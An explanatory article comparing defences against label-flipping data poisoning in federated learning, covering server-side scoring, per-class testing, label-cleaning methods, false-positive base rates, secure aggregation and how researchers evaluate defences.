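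They also prove that, for any number of malicious clients, the trained model stays within a fixed distance of the best possible one. This limit can be very loose, so it allows the failure with ten malicious clients. It grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of parameters to trusted examples, and the sketch model had 12,810 trainable parameters and 1,000 trusted sketches. The proof assumes one training step per round, a loss function with a single minimum, and client data from the same distribution as the root dataset.

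Only one run on the sketches tests the defence against a partial attack. Flips by one or five clients had no effect under plain averaging, so they could not test a defence. The root dataset also came from the same pool as the test sketches, which favours FLTrust. However, FLTrust made a run of 50 rounds only about 6% slower.

### Testing each class separately

A server with trusted examples can also use them as a test set and measure the shared model's recall for each class. This can reveal a targeted flip that has little effect on overall accuracy, since one class is usually a small part of the test set. In *Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ovi and Gangopadhyay, 2025), half of the clients flipped one class of CIFAR-10. Recall for the source class fell by about 65 points, while overall accuracy fell by only 6.

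Precision, the share of examples assigned to a class that really belong there, can show where the misclassified examples went. With 40% of clients malicious on MNIST, Ovi and Gangopadhyay saw recall for the source digit fall from 99% to 73% and precision for the target digit fall from 98% to 78%. These drops are consistent with each other, since with 1,000 test images of each digit, about 260 images of the source digit would join roughly 1,000 correct ones in the target class, making about a fifth of that class wrong. An operator who sees recall drop in one class and precision drop in another can therefore guess the source and target of the flip.

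A per-class test needs more trusted examples than FLTrust does. If a class's true recall is 80%, the standard error of the measured recall is 13 percentage points with 10 examples and 4 points with 100. A balanced root dataset of 100 examples with ten classes has only 10 per class, which is too few to detect anything but a very large drop in recall.

Testing many classes also causes false alarms. Suppose the server raises an alarm whenever recall in any class is more than two standard errors below its usual value. If the classes vary independently, chance alone sets off at least one alarm in 21% of rounds with ten classes and in 90% with 100 classes. A limit of three standard errors reduces the rate for 100 classes to 13%, but misses smaller attacks.

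A drop in recall shows that something has harmed a class, but not which client did it. The operator can still go back to an earlier version of the model. To find the client responsible, the server could apply each client's update separately and repeat the test. This is slow with many clients, and an honest client with no airplanes in its data may also lower recall for airplanes. The server can't do this if the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows it only the combined update. FLTrust in its basic form can't work with secure aggregation either, because it has to score each update.

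### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Anyone with access to the training examples can look for suspicious labels. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) compare each example with its $k$ nearest neighbours, the $k$ training examples most similar to it. If at least a fraction $\eta$ of the neighbours have the most common label among them, they give the example that label. With $k = 10$ and $\eta = 0.8$, a picture labelled "bird" is relabelled "airplane" if at least eight of its ten neighbours are labelled "airplane".

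Paudice and colleagues tested relabelling on three two-class tasks (tumours, spam, and the digits 1 and 7) with 100 training examples each. An attacker with full knowledge of the system chose which labels to flip. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the classifier's error by 2.8 for tumours, 4.5 for spam and 6.0 for digits. With relabelling, the error returned to about its original level for tumours and spam and was slightly higher for digits. They don't report what share of the flipped labels the method found.

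They set $\eta$ to 0.5 in these tests. With two classes, the most common label among an example's neighbours always has a share of at least one half, so every example took that label. This also changes some correct labels where the classes overlap, which probably explains why the method slightly increased the error when there was no attack. Higher values of $\eta$ change fewer labels but protect less well. The defender also needs a small trusted dataset to choose $k$.

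The method depends on most neighbours of a flipped example being correctly labelled. Suppose all 11 neighbours of an airplane are also airplanes, and an attacker has relabelled a random share of them as birds. The majority label is correct 99% of the time if that share is 20%, and 75% of the time if it is 40%. But in the standard federated attack, a malicious client relabels all its airplanes. Their neighbours then have the same wrong label, so the method leaves it unchanged.

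### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, look for wrong labels with the help of a classifier's own predictions. The method has three steps:

1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and let it predict the fifth, then repeat this for the other parts. Every example now has predicted probabilities from a model that never trained on it.
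2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an example if its probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable one.

If the threshold for "circle" is 0.8, the method flags a sketch labelled "donut" when the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being a circle, but not when the probability is 0.7. Each class has its own threshold because a model is more confident about some classes than others.

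Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. Flipping the labels on a random share of one class fits this assumption well. Their method found label errors in MNIST, which people had presumed to be error-free.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes two ways the method can still fail. The model may give the true class a probability below that class's threshold, so the method misses the error. Or another class may reach its own threshold, so the method puts the example in the wrong group.

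### Screening by the clients

Ovi and Gangopadhyay built confident learning into federated training. Each client checks its own labels before training and leaves out the examples that look mislabelled. It can also send the server a "health score" for its data.

| Data | Flipped examples found |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Over 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86% |
| AudioMNIST (spoken digits) | 93% on average |
| UrbanSound8K (city sounds) | 90% on average |

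Ovi and Gangopadhyay call these figures accuracy, apparently meaning the share of flipped examples that the check found. For the two image collections, they also report about 5% false positives. If that means 5% of correctly labelled examples, a client with 900 correct and 100 flipped labels would discard about 88 flipped examples and 45 correct ones. They don't report how much the screening improved the shared model.

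In the audio tests, Ovi and Gangopadhyay flipped 10% to 35% of the training data, and they put the limit for the check at around 35%. The check also fails when a client's data are entirely poisoned. A client that relabels all its airplanes as birds has no examples labelled "airplane", so a model trained only on its data can't learn that class or flag any "bird" as an airplane. The shared model is better suited to checking labels because it has also learned from honest clients. Rahman and colleagues use it in AntiFLipper, though only to measure each client's overall accuracy.

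Real labelling errors can be much harder to find than artificial ones. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares confident learning with a review of 40,000 test pages from a document collection. The review found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages. Confident learning estimated that 2% to 6% of labels were wrong, depending on the model, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong ones. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found 24% to 38% of the wrong labels, but about half or more of the flagged labels were correct.

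The large gap between this result and the rates of 86% to 93% is probably due to the data. Digits and items of clothing have fairly clear classes, while a page can plausibly belong to several document categories. The models in the audit also trained on the collection's original labels, so they would have learned any systematic errors in those labels. High detection rates for flipped digits therefore don't show that a client could clean a messier dataset equally well.

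### Who runs the check

Local screening suits honest clients with bad data, as long as most of their labels are correct. Such a client might be a hospital whose staff have mislabelled some scans, or a bank whose customers have given it false records. Both want a better model, so they have good reason to check their labels.

A malicious client can skip the check, ignore its result, or send a false health score. The operator could build the check into the official training program so that an attacker who can change only the data can't switch it off. But that attacker can still relabel a whole class, which the check can't detect.

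The server needs a way to verify clients' reports before it can trust them. Rahman and colleagues suggest remote attestation, in which a device proves that it is running the approved software, or cryptographic proof that the device did the calculation correctly. The server could also send clients its own test examples, but it would then need trusted data again.

Ovi and Gangopadhyay propose a second method for clients whose data are too badly poisoned to clean. For every training example, each client sends the server a compressed version of the network's internal response and the example's label. The server groups these responses by class and looks for clients whose groups are in unusual places. In a demonstration on MNIST, one client had swapped the labels of 0s and 1s, and its two groups had visibly changed places. They don't give a detection rate for clients. The method also depends on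 clients reporting honestly, and it reveals every example's label to the server, although many federated systems are meant to keep labels private.

| Method | Who runs it | Trusted examples | Access to raw training data | Client's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Server | 100 to 1,000 in these tests | No | No |
| Recall for each class | Server | Ideally 100 or more per class | No | No |
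| Nearest-neighbour relabelling | Holder of the data | A few, to choose $k$ | Yes | Yes |
| Confident learning | Holder of the data | None, but most labels must be correct | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing internal responses | Client and server | None | Client only | Yes |

Only the first two methods work if a client refuses to cooperate, and both need trusted examples that resemble the clients' data. Ovi and Gangopadhyay object that a server in federated learning typically doesn't have such examples. This is a serious obstacle for hospitals that can't share records, but a smaller one for a company that has already trained its model centrally, as in the sketch study.

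## When detection fails or wrongly flags honest clients

Jebreel and colleagues call label flipping "easy to perform and hard to detect", while Nowroozi and colleagues conclude that the server can detect it easily. The two papers mean different things by detection. Jebreel and colleagues want to identify the clients that flipped labels, which they say is hard for older methods. They report that their own method caught every attacker on IID CIFAR-10 data. Nowroozi and colleagues reasoned, without running a detector, that a server would notice when the shared model's accuracy collapsed. The operator would then know that something was wrong, but not which client caused it.

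Even this weaker kind of detection would have failed when one client flipped 3% of its labels in the CIC data, because accuracy didn't fall. The collapses in other runs were probably training failures. The paper's introduction also calls data poisoning simple to set up but challenging to detect, much as Jebreel and colleagues do.

How easy it is to tell malicious updates from honest ones depends on the model and the clients' data. Jebreel and colleagues plotted both kinds of update in several settings. With a small digit model and IID data, the two groups separated clearly whichever part of the update they plotted. With a large CIFAR-10 model, whole updates no longer separated the groups, but the output layer did. When the CIFAR-10 data were also mildly non-IID, even the output layer became unreliable, and only the parameters for the source and target classes separated the groups fairly clearly.

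### Honest clients with unusual data

An honest client that rarely sees one class can send almost the same update as an attacker. Suppose several hospitals train a model to sort chest scans into healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis. A typical hospital has 100 tuberculosis scans among its 1,000, and another honest hospital has only five. A malicious hospital has 100 but labels them all "pneumonia".

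A client's average gradient at each class's output is the average probability the model gives that class, minus the share of the client's scans labeled as that class. The table compares a new model, which gives every class a probability of one third, with a trained model, which gives the true class 0.9 and each of the others 0.05.

| Hospital | Labels: healthy, pneumonia, tuberculosis | New model, pneumonia output | New model, tuberculosis output | Trained model, pneumonia output | Trained model, tuberculosis output |
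|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 600, 300, 100 | +0.033 | +0.233 | +0.005 | +0.035 |
| Honest, few tuberculosis cases | 600, 395, 5 | −0.062 | +0.328 | −0.009 | +0.049 |
| Malicious | 600, 400, 0 | −0.067 | +0.333 | −0.095 | +0.135 |

Early in training, the unusual honest hospital looks nearly the same as the attacker, so a detector that excludes one will probably exclude the other. Once the model is trained, the honest hospital looks much more like the typical one, so a server that waits before excluding anyone will wrongly exclude fewer honest hospitals. Waiting helps less if clients take many training steps per round, because a hospital with only five tuberculosis scans may train its copy of the model to almost never predict tuberculosis.

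The most extreme case is a client whose data contains only one class. Jebreel and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, ten for each digit, and had some of the clients with sevens relabel them as ones. The attackers' updates formed a cluster next to the cluster of honest clients with ones. The version of their method for such data discards the smaller of two clusters that point to the same class, along with any client that fits into no cluster. They report no false positives.

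That result depends on each class having several honest clients. The method needs at least two similar clients to form a cluster, so it would probably discard an honest client that was the only one with data from its class. A specialist hospital could easily be that client, and its data would be the hardest to replace.

### One poisoned client in ten

Peng and colleagues tested their theorems about plain averaging with ten clients, one of which was poisoned. They divided the data at random, in mildly different proportions, or with each class assigned to a single client. The poisoned client used either the static or the dynamic flip.

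The best aggregation rule depended on how the data was divided among clients. In softmax regression on MNIST, plain averaging was clearly the worst on IID data. On the mildly non-IID data, FABA and LFighter did best. When each client held one class, plain averaging did best, though every rule fell well short of the accuracy without an attack.

A small image network trained on CIFAR-10 gave broadly similar results. Most rules did well on IID data. On mildly non-IID data, averaging, FABA and LFighter stayed close to the accuracy without an attack, while trimmed mean and centred clipping did worse. With one class per client, averaging again did best and trimmed mean failed. Averaging generally still did best on this data when two or three of the ten clients were poisoned.

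Peng and colleagues also varied the skew and the share of labels that the poisoned client flipped. The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network on MNIST. The parameter β controls how the classes are divided among the clients. At β = 1 the mix of classes differs mildly between clients, and at β = 0.01 almost all the examples of any given class belong to one client.

| β | Labels flipped by the poisoned client | Plain mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
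|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 94.4% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 1 | All | 94.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.05 | None | 94.7% | 93.2% | 89.8% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| 0.05 | All | 85.7% | 89.5% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| 0.03 | None | 94.3% | 93.0% | 86.3% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
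| 0.01 | All | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

The rows without flipped labels show how much accuracy drops when honest clients are wrongly excluded. At β = 0.03, LFighter lowered accuracy by 9 points although nobody was attacking. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so this is roughly the drop from losing one class. LFighter always discards a group of clients, and here it presumably discarded an honest group that held most of the examples of one digit.

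This also explains why LFighter did better under attack. At β = 0.03, accuracy was 8.8 points higher when the poisoned client flipped all its labels than when it flipped none. Flipping every label made the poisoned client stand out, so LFighter probably discarded it instead of an honest one. Flipping only 80% of the labels did more damage than flipping them all, and accuracy with LFighter under that partial attack was 83.1%, compared with 91.6% for plain averaging.

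At β = 0.01, plain averaging lost 9.5 points when the poisoned client flipped all its labels, again about one class's worth of accuracy. That client probably held nearly all the examples of one digit, so few correct labels for that digit remained and no aggregation rule could have recovered it. Averaging beat trimmed mean because it lost only that class, while trimmed mean lost more than two classes' worth.

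Peng and colleagues recommend plain averaging when clients' data are very different, but this advice is hard to apply if the operator doesn't know how different they are. Jebreel and colleagues suggest asking clients which classes they hold, or inferring this from the gradient at each output, which is negative only for classes the client has. Both options reveal something about the clients' data, and the operator still has to judge how different the data must be before plain averaging is the better choice. The table also gives only one figure for each setting, without showing how much it would vary between runs.

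Robust rules can also be less accurate than plain averaging when there are many attackers. In Rahman and colleagues' tests on moderately non-IID CIFAR-10 data, 40% of clients swapped all their labels. Plain averaging reached 51.0% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for Multi-Krum and 37.8% for FLAME. The median reached 60.9%, so not every robust rule is harmful on skewed data.

### Honest Score client selection

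*Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* proposes a defence built for non-IID data. The server needs a clean test set with equal numbers of each class. In each round, it tests the shared model and every client's model on each class separately. A class on which the shared model does badly gets a high risk value, equal to one minus its accuracy. A client's honest score is the sum, over all classes, of its accuracy multiplied by the risk:

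$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{c} \text{accuracy}_{i,c}\,(1 - \text{shared accuracy}_c)$$

The server averages the updates of the clients with the highest scores and ignores the rest. In the paper's example, the shared model is 24%, 55% and 57% accurate on three classes, so the risks are 0.76, 0.45 and 0.43. One client's model is 71%, 82% and 65% accurate on these classes, and another's is 41%, 80% and 97% accurate. Both average about 73%, but the first client's score is 1.19 and the second's is 1.09. The second client is more suspicious because its model does badly on the class where the shared model is least accurate.

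The experiments used 20 clients, including five malicious ones that relabelled class 5 as class 8. The clients were in four groups, each with its own main classes, which made up 80% or 90% of each client's data. The table shows overall accuracy.

| Data | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | Honest Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80% favoured classes | 65.5% | 68.7% | 73.5% | 73.7% | 87.2% |
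| MNIST, 90% | 65.0% | 65.7% | 67.2% | 72.5% | 88.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 80% | 67.6% | 62.1% | 70.5% | 69.1% | 76.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 90% | 65.1% | 56.4% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 75.6% |

On IID digits, the four older methods all reached 84% to 85% under the same attack. With 90% favoured classes, recall for the digit 5 was 2% or less with all four and 66% with Honest Score.

With Krum and the median, both older methods, much of the loss came from the digits 8 and 9, whose labels nobody had changed. Recall was zero for these two digits as well as the attacked one, which accounts for the whole fall in accuracy from about 85% to 65%. Both methods had apparently excluded the honest clients that held most of the 8s and 9s. FLTrust also struggled on the non-IID digits, where the attackers still had about 10% of the weight in round 100. On IID data, it had cut their weight to zero by round 90.

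The comparison leaves out plain averaging on the non-IID data, where Peng and colleagues found it can beat robust rules. It also has no non-IID runs without an attack, so readers can't tell how much damage came from the attackers and how much from the defences.

Honest Score needs more information than most detectors. The server has to know roughly how many attackers there are, because it keeps a fixed share of clients in every round. The server's test set was 5% as large as the training data, or 3,000 images for MNIST, and a server with that many labelled digits might train a reasonable digit model without any clients. The scheme also assumes that clients hold similarly varied data. If tuberculosis were the shared model's weakest class, the honest hospital with five cases would probably get a low score too.

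### Why most flagged clients may be honest

Suppose 1% of 10,000 clients are malicious, and a detector flags 95% of malicious clients and 5% of honest ones. It flags 95 of the 100 attackers and 495 of the 9,900 honest clients. Only 95 of the 590 flagged clients, or 16%, are malicious. In general, if a share $\pi$ of clients is malicious, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, the malicious share of flagged clients is

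$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

This problem is easy to miss in experiments because they usually include many attackers. The table shows the formula's results for the example and for the two pairs of error rates that Shrestha and Joshi measured for their screening method. The calculations assume that the rates would stay the same with fewer attackers.

| Detection rate and false-positive rate | 20% malicious | 1% malicious | 0.1% malicious |
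|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% (example) | 83% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 95.8% and 9.7% (moderately non-IID) | 71% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 88.6% and 23.1% (strongly non-IID) | 49% | 4% | 0.4% |

If 0.1% of clients are malicious, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for large systems, at least 98 of every 100 flagged clients would be honest in all three cases. If 1% are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of them would need a false-positive rate below 1% for half of the clients it flags to be malicious.

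Checking clients twice would help if the errors were independent. An honest client would then fail both checks only 0.25% of the time, and in the first example, 78% of the clients that failed both would be malicious. But a hospital with few tuberculosis cases will still have few in the next round. If the same 5% of honest clients fail every time, repeated checks hardly improve the result.

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that AntiFLipper has this weakness. Its limit of six low-trust rounds protects a client with a few bad rounds, but not one whose data are always unusual. The count also never goes down, so an honest client whose trust was too low in one round out of 20 would reach the limit after about 120 rounds on average.

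The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Reducing a client's weight for one round does little harm, even if most flags are false. Permanent exclusion or an accusation of fraud needs much stronger evidence, such as an inspection of the client's labels.

### When the server can't see individual updates

Updates can reveal a lot about the data behind them, so some systems use secure aggregation. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and −1. A and B share the number 40, A and C share 7, and B and C share −13.

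| Client | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 40 + 7 | 49 |
| B | 5 − 40 − 13 | −48 |
| C | −1 − 7 + 13 | 5 |
| Sum | 2 + 5 − 1 | 6 |

The server learns that the updates add up to 6, but not what any client contributed. Real systems mask every parameter in this way and include extra steps for clients that drop out.

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server. Khan and colleagues note that most defences assume the server has complete access to these updates. Krum, the median, FoolsGold, LFighter and Honest Score all need that access. A server with trusted examples can still test the shared model on each class.

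One compromise is to reveal the sum for small groups of clients. In an earlier example, flipping 100 of a client's 1,000 labels moved its average gradient by 0.1, while chance differences between honest clients had a standard deviation of about 0.0095. One attacker among ten clients moves the group's average by 0.01, and the standard deviation of that average is 0.003, so the attack is still visible on IID data. Among 100 clients, the shift and the standard deviation are both about 0.001, so the attack looks like chance. Smaller groups make detection easier but give each client less privacy. If the server rejects a group of ten because of one attacker, it also rejects nine honest clients.

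Rahman and colleagues cite a defence against label flipping that combines secure aggregation with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. It gives stronger confidentiality but needs more computation. In another defence, Cronus, clients send their models' predictions instead of parameters. Khan and colleagues explain that this prevents privacy attacks that require the parameters and gives a malicious client fewer numbers to manipulate.

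AntiFLipper doesn't need to examine updates, but clients in its tests still sent their models to the server, so it adds no privacy by itself. It could probably work with secure aggregation if the server told each client its trust weight and the client multiplied its update by that weight before masking it. Rahman and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would depend on the same protected software as the accuracy reports.

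### How researchers test defences

Khan and colleagues' survey of 50 defence papers shows how often researchers choose conditions that favour the defence.

| Choice | Share of papers | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST as the test data | About 30% | Models learn it easily, even under attack |
| IID data | About 50% | Honest clients look alike, so attackers stand out |
| Simple attacks, including label flipping | About 40% | They do little harm even without a defence |
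| Slow training with one gradient per round | About 40% | Attackers have more time to do damage |
| Cross-device setting | 24% | Most papers ignore the conditions of large systems |
| Results for individual clients | 4% | Averages hide harm to clients with unusual data |

Slow training makes attacks look stronger, but most of the other choices make defences look better than they are. MNIST can be a poor test of defences, as Peng and colleagues' results show. At β = 5, where the clients' data were most alike, all five rules scored between 93.7% and 94.4% whether the poisoned client flipped all its labels or none. Plain averaging was already accurate under attack, so the experiment couldn't have shown that a defence worked. Jebreel and colleagues also found that plain averaging worked well under attack on IID digits.

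Because the surveyed papers focus on small systems, their results for detectors that build up a record of each client may not hold in larger ones. Khan and colleagues point out that defences which need regular past updates don't suit cross-device systems, where each client takes part in only some rounds. AntiFLipper excludes a client only after six low-trust rounds, so it could never exclude a phone that takes part once per model. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, every client took part in every round until the server excluded it.

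Almost no papers report results for individual clients, so published results rarely show the harm that defences do to honest clients with unusual data. Khan and colleagues found that performance varied a lot between clients under two of the defences they tested. They recommend reporting accuracy for each client and each class.

Their objection to label flipping as a test needs some qualification. They are mainly interested in attackers who manipulate updates to ruin the whole model, and label flipping is a weak substitute for that kind of attack. But it is the right test for a defence meant only to stop label flipping, as long as the researchers don't claim that the defence stops other attacks too.

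Detectors for label flipping may miss other attacks because they look for signs that other attackers can avoid. LFighter examines the parameters for two classes, so an attacker who edits its own update could keep the values from honest training there and make the damaging changes in other layers. A successful backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the class-by-class tests in Honest Score would probably miss it. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend testing defences with attacks designed to evade them, and wrote one against FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates differ from what their past updates predict.

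A defense that withstands stronger attacks can still fail against label flipping. Trimmed mean can withstand updates of any size from a minority of clients, but it did worse than plain averaging against a single label flipper when each client had data from only one class.
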